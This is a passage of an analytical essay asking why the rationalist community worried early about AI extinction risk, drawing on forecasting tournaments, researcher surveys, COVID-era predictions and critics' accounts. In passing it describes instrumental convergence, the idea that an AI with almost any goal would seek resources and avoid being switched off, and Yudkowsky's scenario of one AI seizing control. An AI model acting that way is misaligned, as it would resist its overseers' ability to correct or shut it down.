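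Robin Hanson is a harder case for the view that these traits explain the early concern. He had known the argument for as long as anyone and shared a blog with Yudkowsky. He had signed up for cryonics, promoted betting markets as a way of running governments, and later wrote a book about an economy of simulated human minds. As an economist, he was comfortable with expected value. It would be hard to call him easily embarrassed or unwilling to take ideas seriously.

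In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog for weeks. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, perhaps within days. Hanson answered that useful innovations are mostly small and spread between firms, so many AIs would advance together and no single project could seize control. He did expect machines to transform the economy and future minds to have values unlike ours, but he pointed out that descendants have always had different values from their ancestors.

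Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how intelligence grows and about what counts as a bad outcome. How someone answers those questions doesn't depend on how brave or open-minded they are. Hanson had most of the traits and years of exposure to Yudkowsky but did not come to share his worry, which also counts against the founder effect as an explanation.

### Superforecasters and experts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. Participants first made estimates alone, then worked in teams, initially with members of their own group and later in mixed teams. They could win money for accuracy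 and for writing persuasive explanations.

| Before 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |

In the first two rows, the experts are the AI specialists. They considered extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

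Superforecasters estimate the probability of unfamiliar events as a hobby or for a living, and they are unusually good at it. If a willingness to reason in probabilities led people to fear AI, they should have been among the most worried. Reasoning about expected value is slightly different, because it also involves multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. Even their figure of 0.38 percent implies about 30 million deaths on average, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety. But a person can estimate the probability without doing the multiplication, or do it and still not feel that the result calls for a change of career.

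About four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. People who study existential risk professionally have often chosen the subject because they were already worried about it, and they work with others who did the same. The experts' higher risk estimates could reflect better knowledge, selection, social influence or all three, and the tournament wasn't designed to separate them.

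In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts that had come due. Across 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI's performance on difficult tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by that year, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

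The people who were worried about AI were less wrong about the speed of progress, which is one part of the argument for AI risk. That doesn't show they were right about the danger, because how fast AI improves is a separate question from whether it will kill anyone. The institute found no relation between how accurate people's short-term forecasts had been and how high they put the risk of extinction. A superforecaster who had expected faster progress might have predicted more useful software but no greater risk of extinction.

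The institute also tried to find out what the disagreement was about. In 2023 it paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe this century was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The groups agreed fairly well about the next few years but disagreed much more about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that the world was about to change drastically, while the worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was enough to put the burden on the optimists.

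The disagreement seems much like one between people who distrust clever arguments and people who follow them. But the sceptics had taken this idea seriously in the ordinary sense, since they had studied it for weeks and were being paid for accuracy. If the trait caused the early worry, it must include a low standard of proof for surprising conclusions, which is a less flattering description than LessWrong's.

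### AI researchers

AI Impacts, where Grace is lead researcher, first surveyed the field in 2016, when the community had been worried for well over a decade. The median respondent then gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in late 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

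In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave the same odds for 2047. Their estimate of the danger hardly changed, and the typical AI researcher had apparently been modestly worried since at least 2016.

Critics doubt that the figures mean much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because many questions assumed that machines able to do everything would one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill anyone. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation, suspected that people with less email and stronger opinions were more likely to answer. Others pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from funders linked to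 effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the better collections of arguments against the risk, and that her colleagues disagree among themselves.

Mitchell's point is the easiest to put a number on. About 20,000 people received an invitation, so roughly 14 percent answered. If half of these gave 5 percent or more, and nobody who stayed away would have done so, the true share is

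0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07

or 7 percent of the field. If everyone who stayed away would have agreed with them, it is 93 percent. The real figure is surely not close to either end, but the survey alone can't say where it lies.

A smaller survey from 2025 bears more directly on why experts differ. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. This idea has been a standard part of the case for worry since about 2008. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, or worried people may go looking for it. Neither explanation assumes that the unconcerned experts were timid. Many of them had never encountered the reasoning that alarmed LessWrong, despite working in AI.

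Well-known researchers who changed their minds about AI risk usually cited progress in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both had defended neural networks through decades of scepticism, but that experience with an unpopular idea did not make them early to worry about AI risk.

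### Early 2020

Members of the rationalist community have often cited COVID-19 as evidence that their habits of thought work, but the dates provide more mixed evidence. The pandemic looked like a much faster version of the argument about AI. A few people became alarmed about a strange danger, respectable people called them hysterical, and within weeks everyone could see who had been right.

| Date | Event |
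|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Taiwan starts checking passengers on flights from Wuhan |
| 26 January 2020 | Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb, who study complex systems and risk, call for drastic limits on travel |
| 27 January | Matthew Barnett warns on the EA Forum that the outbreak could become a global catastrophe |
| 17 February | Hanson proposes deliberately infecting some volunteers early, to spread out the burden on hospitals |
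| 19 February | American share prices reach a record high |
| 20 February | Superforecasters give a 3 percent chance of more than 200,000 cases within a month |
| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control tells Americans to expect severe disruption |
| 27 February | Jacob Falkovich publishes "Seeing the Smoke" |
| 2 March | Scott Alexander publishes his first long post on the virus |
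| 11 March | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic |

Falkovich, a rationalist blogger, took the title of his essay from the smoke-filled room experiment. He listed the bad things the virus might do to his readers, such as ruining their travel plans or killing an elderly relative, then joked that the worst would be getting caught preparing for it before someone in authority had given permission. He wanted to give them that permission. The essay is probably the purest application of the embarrassment theory to a live emergency, and its advice was good. But it came two days after a senior government official had given much the same warning on national news, and after share prices had already fallen by more than a tenth.

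Other members were quicker. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had been on the Extropian list and later wrote for LessWrong, bought options in February that would pay out if the market fell, and made a large profit. His bet is better evidence than an essay would have been, because he stood to lose money if he was wrong. But many people outside the community were earlier than most people in it, including officials in Taiwan, who remembered the SARS epidemic of 2003. By mid-February, epidemiologists such as Marc Lipsitch at Harvard were predicting that a large part of the world's adults would catch the virus. Chinese doctors knew before any of them, and some got into trouble with the police for saying so.

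Experience or good information explains most of these cases, without any special personality traits. The rationalists had neither advantage, so their record on the pandemic still needs explaining. But they were only a few weeks ahead of the newspapers, a much smaller lead than their twenty years on AI.

Rationalists also made mistakes about the pandemic. In late February LessWrong collected practical advice, and one popular suggestion was to cover door handles with copper tape, which kills germs on surfaces, but the virus turned out to spread mostly through the air. In December 2020 Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly posts were the community's main source on the pandemic, thought a new variant would more likely than not cause a large wave in America the following spring, but the wave that came was fairly small.

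Alexander offered a different explanation in April 2020, in "A Failure, but Not of Prediction". He thought the experts and journalists who played down the virus had failed by treating a danger as false until somebody proved it, rather than by being especially bad at forecasting. Investors and superforecasters had missed the danger too, and he thought it may have been impossible to know in February what would happen. In his view, if the experts and journalists had given disaster a 10 percent chance and asked how much preparation that justified, they would have told people to get ready.

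On this account, the useful trait was explicit expected-value reasoning, whereas Falkovich had credited indifference to embarrassment for the same early reaction. Both essays are persuasive and describe roughly the same people.

### Why a correct warning doesn't identify the trait

The community's early warning about the pandemic doesn't show which of those two competing explanations is right. If people who don't mind looking foolish and people who multiply probabilities by stakes would each give an early warning about 60 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule the warning is no evidence for one explanation over the other. Nor does it distinguish either from a third explanation, that members spent a lot of time online and followed a few people who read Chinese news. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would compare individuals who had seen the same reports by the same date, and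 check whether those who don't mind looking foolish or those who multiply probabilities by stakes stocked up on groceries first.

Judging a group by one success also ignores any false alarms it raised. If one of 20 new outbreaks becomes a pandemic, a group that panics about all 20 will be right about the pandemic, and so will a group that panics about only three, including that one. An observer who looks only at 2020 can't tell the two groups apart, although the second has far better judgement. Joy complained in 2003 that Americans treated SARS as "a TV story about a bunch of people wearing masks". He was right that people should take epidemics more seriously, but SARS subsided that summer.

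Hanson and the superforecasters further complicate the comparison with AI. Hanson was concerned early about the virus but was not worried about AI. The superforecasters were relaxed about both, and events have since exceeded their February forecast about the virus and their forecasts of AI progress. Two dangers are too few to establish a pattern, but Hanson's case is some evidence against the idea that a single trait produces early alarm about everything.

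### Who worries now

Nearly three quarters of Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and human survival, so people with this worry are no longer a distinct type. But the number who report it depends a lot on how pollsters ask. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, while 58 percent mentioned climate change and 25 percent mentioned asteroids or something else from space. When YouGov offered a list the year before, 17 percent picked AI.

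The researchers suggested two explanations for the gap. People may not think of AI until somebody brings it up, or they may think of it but find it too silly to write down. The second explanation is the embarrassment theory again, and one would expect embarrassment to have the least effect in an anonymous survey. The first seems more likely, and it matches the experience of Joy, who knew fictional robots well but didn't think of them as a danger until Kurzweil brought them up.

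*Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found that people's backgrounds explain very little of how concerned they are about AI. It analysed an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults, who rated 16 worries about AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence. People who worried about one tended to worry about the rest, so the report used each person's average rating as a measure of general concern. Age, education, income, politics and self-reported knowledge of AI didn't predict it. Women were more concerned than men by a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and people who called themselves spiritual were also slightly more concerned. All the characteristics together accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in concern.

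The two traits that predict concern among the public today are being female and being religious, whereas the early rationalists were overwhelmingly male and mostly atheists. This may be partly because the 16 worries are mostly about everyday harms. In the British survey, which asked only about extinction, men were slightly more likely than women to mention AI, though the difference may have been due to chance.

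Timing probably matters more. To worry about AI in 2000, a person had to come across an obscure argument, accept it even though experts seemed to disagree, and tolerate being thought odd. Today the argument is on the evening news and many experts agree with it. A trait that strongly affected who worried in 2000 could have almost no influence now, in which case a 2026 survey of the public would not detect its earlier importance.

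## What ethnographers, journalists and critics observed

By the time outsiders studied the rationalists at length, the worry about AI was almost twenty years old. As far as Aaronson knows, the first book about them was Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), and the academic studies and more hostile books came later. These writers therefore met an established community with offices, donors and a huge archive, too late to see anybody become worried in 2000. They mostly explained the community by ideology, money or friendship rather than by its members' traits.

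### Visitors and readers

Chivers, a British science journalist who had studied philosophy, wanted to know whether the danger from AI was real and whether he should fear for his two children. He interviewed leading rationalists in the Bay Area and elsewhere and read their online writing. Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions over Skype. According to Aaronson, nearly all earlier outsiders had judged the rationalists' ideas by how quirky or offensive they were rather than by whether they were true.

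Chivers kept raising objections that would have refuted the rationalists' case if they were right, and his hosts enjoyed it. That fits the claim that members take ideas seriously, although people can enjoy an argument without changing their minds. His book gives less support to the idea that they don't care what others think. In 2014 feminist bloggers mocked Aaronson for a comment about his miserable adolescence, and Alexander answered them with what Chivers calls a furious 10,000-word defence, which suggests that he was not indifferent to the ridicule.

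Another reviewer, who has mostly been an insider since 2012, calls Chivers a "quasi-outsider", and Aaronson expected critics to say he was secretly a rationalist. Members probably showed a friendly visitor their best side.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and says it found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

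The study's introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models. The student needs no unusual traits, only a conscience and a wish for like-minded company. This describes a founder effect without using the term, but in the 2010s and 2020s, when there was already a campus group to join. The study examines how the community keeps itself going rather than how it began. One LessWrong reader complained that they couldn't find the main finding in the introduction.

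Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, combined interviews with criticism of the science in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He spoke to Yudkowsky, and at Trajan House in Oxford, then home to several effective altruist organisations, he interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord and the futurist Anders Sandberg, who was wearing a cryonics medallion. Becker thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about nearly everything but sincere. His account describes three of the five traits unflatteringly. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that the people he studied believe only what they can quantify, have a quasi-religious faith in their picture of the future, and rely on "bad readings of science fiction". The people he criticises include billionaires who want to build AI as fast as possible, so these habits alone can't explain why some people fear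 it.

Observers usually use the word "nerd" when they touch on neurodivergence. Becker uses it with affection and says he has a lot in common with the people he criticises. Chivers met members who seemed cold or aloof. A nerd may be autistic, or may just be socially awkward and good at mathematics, and an observer can't reliably tell which.

### Transhumanism and its promises

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer the best-known ideological explanation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to the *TESCREAL* page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists think the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Gebru and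 Torres traced these movements back to eugenics, and they treat the seven as one bundle in their 2024 paper in *First Monday*. DAIR says they asked what motivates people to try to build AGI, so their work mainly explains the ambition to build AGI rather than the fear of it.

Transhumanism probably explains why certain people were thinking about superhuman machines in the 1990s, when hardly anyone else was, but it doesn't explain which of them became frightened. If it had also caused the fear, transhumanists should have been more worried than other people who knew as much about computers. Bostrom fits this pattern. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a profile of him, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001 he was writing about dangers that might stop humanity from reaching a transhuman future. Someone who expects a magnificent future has more to lose.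 But the Extropians were also transhumanists, and they attacked Joy for his warning. Yudkowsky was a committed transhumanist for years before he became afraid, and Wiener and Joy worried without wanting a transhuman future.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, makes a similar reply from inside the community. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The shared assumptions make the two men's argument possible but don't settle it. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres, a former longtermist,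 also supports a moratorium on AI research.

According to a critical summary of Becker's book on the EA Forum, he thinks effective altruists and rationalists are ultimately driven by a fear of death. That would explain their interest in cryonics but not their worry about AI, because, as Bostrom's 2003 argument implies, people who fear dying of old age should want advanced AI soon. And in 1998, when Yudkowsky was in the greatest hurry to build it, he told a mailing list that he accepted a painful death as a possible consequence.

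Becker also suggests that a desire for certainty plays a role. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he told Riley that he had resented French at school because he found it harder than his other subjects, and that somebody with a great drive for certainty will have a bad time in English class. Such people may prefer a future they can calculate. Yet rationalists are known for saying "30 percent" where others would say yes or no. Riley answers that they tolerate uncertainty only when it comes with numbers, which could be true. A fair test would be to give rationalists and other programmers one of the questionnaires psychologists use to measure how badly people need definite answers.

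Becker also thinks that Yudkowsky's sense of mission comforts him, even though the mission is to prevent an apocalypse. Becker admits that his own work gives him the same comfort. If so, any cause could provide it, and it doesn't explain why these people chose AI risk. Becker jokes that he is "playing psychoanalyst" and that it will get him into trouble. Chivers called one of his chapters "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", according to the contents list at Barnes & Noble, so he seems to have been warier of the method.

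Other writers see a resemblance to religion. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* argues that computing culture keeps reusing religious patterns because people developed them to cope with anxiety about death and the future. Cade Metz, a reporter for *The New York Times*, made a similar comparison in 2025 while working on a book about the community. Zack Davis, a member since the late 2000s, published his correspondence with Metz. At 17, Davis had written in a diary that dreams of a technological utopia resembled stories of salvation but were more plausible.

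Davis asks why, if the appeal was religious, Yudkowsky won the followers and Kurzweil didn't. Kurzweil promised immortality and superintelligence, so he fits the religious pattern better. An organisation linked to Kurzweil bought the Singularity Summit's name in 2012, and Davis says nobody has heard of the event since. Davis thinks technical people followed Yudkowsky because his philosophy of reasoning sounded credible to them. Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, told Metz, less flatteringly, that predicting an apocalypse wins attention faster than being right does. Neither Davis nor Vassar tested his theory, but the comparison is a good one because Yudkowsky and Kurzweil predicted the same event and only Yudkowsky, the pessimist, founded a lasting movement.

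### Wealthy donors

In a review of Becker's book, the political scientist Dave Karpf says that the thinkers it covers and the technology billionaires support each other. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his foundation's Future Fund, which Ahmed and colleagues say helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream.

Donors explain what happened later much better than they explain the early worry about AI. The Singularity Institute's main backer was paying for someone to build AI when Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger, and the donations in the 2014 census show ordinary members giving money rather than receiving it. Later, donors' grants paid for jobs, courses and research that a few enthusiasts could never have afforded.

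One of the Future Fund's own projects complicates the picture. In 2022 Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis changed its mind about AI by a set amount. It gave a 15 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if someone developed AGI by 2070. An entrant could win by moving that figure down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent. In terms of odds,

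15% to 7%: (0.15 / 0.85) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 2.3

15% to 35%: (0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.1

so a sceptic had to shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 and a pessimist by a factor of 3.1. The sceptic's task was, if anything, slightly easier. A donor who only wanted to buy alarm wouldn't have set those terms. But the fund was judging its own opinions, and it invited entries on the community's forums. People who had found the whole subject silly were unlikely to enter, and even 7 percent would leave plenty to worry about. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

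Becker attributes the billionaires' own beliefs to self-interest. He told Hendrix that they have found a philosophy in which saving the world and getting rich happen to require the same actions. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, accepts much of Becker's argument but notes that ordinary engineers and writers face fewer such temptations. He thinks the great majority of the community are not unusually hypocritical. There was very little money in fearing AI in 2003, so self-interest explains the fear least well in the years when it was rare.

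### A danger that suits programmers

Becker writes that rationalists want to reduce all problems to computer science. If a machine is the greatest danger and a well-designed machine is the only protection against it, programmers are the most important people in the world. Aaron Swartz had earlier suspected something similar about people who like to sit and think.

On this theory, people who worry about AI should favour technical remedies and neglect political ones, and their research does look like that. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025. About 72 percent covered just three subjects: how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. Nearly 94 percent relied on automated measurements, and only about 1 percent studied people. However, 97 percent of the papers had appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing,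 where nearly everybody measures models. The papers also came from a large modern profession whose members may have no connection with LessWrong.

The remedies that the most worried people propose count against the theory that the danger attracted them because it made their own skills decisive. MIRI spent years on mathematics, but Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop AI research under an international treaty, which programmers can't bring about by writing code. Joy, an even more successful programmer, called for scientists to give up whole areas of research. If the theory were right, both men should have resisted a solution that made their skills nearly useless.

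The theory also predicts more worry among other programmers than there was. AI researchers had the most relevant skills, and in the early 2000s they could have cast themselves as humanity's saviours just as easily, but hardly any did. An appeal to vanity may have influenced which members stayed and what they worked on, but something else must have made them believe in the danger.

### A close circle of friends

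*The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, by a historian outside the community, offers the simplest explanation, pointing out that Bostrom, Alexander, Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and the investor Peter Thiel are all no more than one acquaintance apart. Farrell likewise says that a single community of rationalists, longtermists and Singularity enthusiasts has captured the debate about AI. Karpf, in *Here lies humanity dead by fancy*, jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. Metz told Davis that he could predict what people would do from how close they were to the ideology. Davis later wished he had asked which traits Metz was looking at.

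Some people clearly came to worry about AI risk through people they knew, as Tallinn did, which fits a social explanation. But specialists in any small subject tend to know one another, so their friendships alone can't show whether they persuaded each other or met because they already agreed. Hanson was also near the center of this social network for years and remained unconvinced.

Aaronson's friendships in the community made him take the argument about AI risk more seriously, but didn't persuade him of its conclusion. Two of his four reasons for growing closer to the community were social, including its support for him in 2014. A commenter replied that these are good reasons to join a club but weak ones for joining an intellectual movement. Aaronson hadn't fully joined the movement, however, and wrote in 2019 that he still didn't know whether AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime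 or even within 500 years.

The community's isolation from universities may have strengthened the effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual world, which let them escape academia's faults but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed has since described AI safety as a community sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. She also connects it with American fear of China. That fear may well influence policy today, but it is hard to find in the arguments on SL4, where people debated whether a machine would kill everyone regardless of who built it.

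*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) suggests that newcomers don't need years among friends to become concerned about AI risk. It surveyed people before and after an evening at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The evening included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions, and 89 people completed both surveys.

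| Prior familiarity with the subject | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 0% |
| Self-described experts | 0% | 20% |

Afterwards the median attendee gave a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe loss of human power. It seems that many people without unusual traits or rationalist friends can become more worried in a couple of hours if somebody presents the argument well. But Soares co-wrote both the survey and the book and works for MIRI, and people who attend an evening event for a book with that title are not typical. No comparison group heard a different talk, so the newcomers may have responded to the argument, to a confident speaker or to the mood of the room.

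### Open-minded or credulous?

Admirers and critics often describe the same behaviour and disagree about what to call it.

| Behaviour | Admiring description | Critical description |
|---|---|---|
| Following an argument to a strange conclusion | Going wherever ideas lead (Aaronson) | Trusting an inside track on the truth (Becker) |
| Giving probabilities for things that have never happened | Making claims that can turn out wrong (Davis) | Dressing up guesses as mathematics (Riley) |
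| Debating people whom other forums would ban | Being charitable to opponents (Aaronson) | Falling for the same bad ideas (*The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*) |

Chivers describes how misogynists and white nationalists found rationalists willing to argue with them politely and gathered on rationalist forums, which damaged the community's reputation. The historian considers it worse that some prominent members came to accept claims about race and IQ. The same openness could have brought both those claims and the argument about AI into the community.

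Some critics defend closed-mindedness as a sensible policy. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) argues that outsiders are prudent to distrust a community's longer chains of reasoning, because each step is another opportunity for wishful thinking. If every step has a 5 percent chance of hiding a fatal mistake, a five-step argument has a 77 percent chance of containing none (0.95⁵), but a twenty-step argument has only a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰). Vassar would answer that the argument about AI is short, and that cab drivers and shop workers grasp it more readily than educated people do. Metz had dismissed a case for AI arriving soon by saying "That's an argument". Davis objects that the view that it won't arrive soon also rests on arguments, and that someone who checks only one side for mistakes will go wrong however carefully they check.

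Rationalists do reject some conclusions. Brennan says that they and effective altruists call the point where they stop following an argument "getting off the crazy train". One person accepts the danger from AI but not the claim that a larger, less happy population can be better than a smaller, happier one. Another thinks everyone may be living in a simulation but finds ethics with infinite numbers too wild. When asked how they chose where to stop, they shift uncomfortably and want to change the subject. Brennan contrasts them with professional ethicists, who, according to studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, mostly ignore their own findings outside the classroom. Rationalists therefore seem unusual in acting on strange arguments, but they may stop more from discomfort than because they have found a flaw.

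Rationalists also criticise their leaders in public. In *More Was Possible*, Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the community, and found it less coherent than their earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense. Blind followers wouldn't have published that review, but a reader can dislike the book and still have absorbed its main conclusion from the same writers years before.

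What separates open-minded people from credulous ones is how they respond to bad arguments. A researcher could repeat the Harvard event on a subject where specialists already know the answer, giving some people a sound argument and others an equally polished one with a serious flaw. The useful figure would be

discrimination = share persuaded by the sound argument − share persuaded by the flawed one

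Suppose, with invented figures, that the sound argument persuades 60 percent of rationalists and 60 percent of another group, while the flawed one persuades 10 percent of the rationalists and 55 percent of the others. The rationalists would score 50 points and the others 5. An observer who saw only their reactions to the sound argument would think the two groups were equally open-minded. People who distrust everything would score zero if 5 percent of them accepted each argument, the same score as people who believe whatever they hear.
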